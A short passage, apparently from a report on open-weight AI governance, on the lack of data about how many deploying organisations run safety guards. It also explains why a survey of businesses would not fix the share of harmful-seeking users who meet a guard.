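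*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) warns that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks, but does not quantify "many". The Capgemini survey, as reported by Cybernews, covers companies' plans to use the models but not whether they install guards. Help Net Security's account of the Microsoft and Nvidia guidance also gives no figure for guard use.

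A survey could ask businesses whether they run a guard, which one, and at what threshold. The answers would help estimate the risk from their customers and employees, but they wouldn't give *g* for all users. For example, if nine in ten installations had a guard but everyone seeking harmful answers used the unguarded ones, *g* would be zero.
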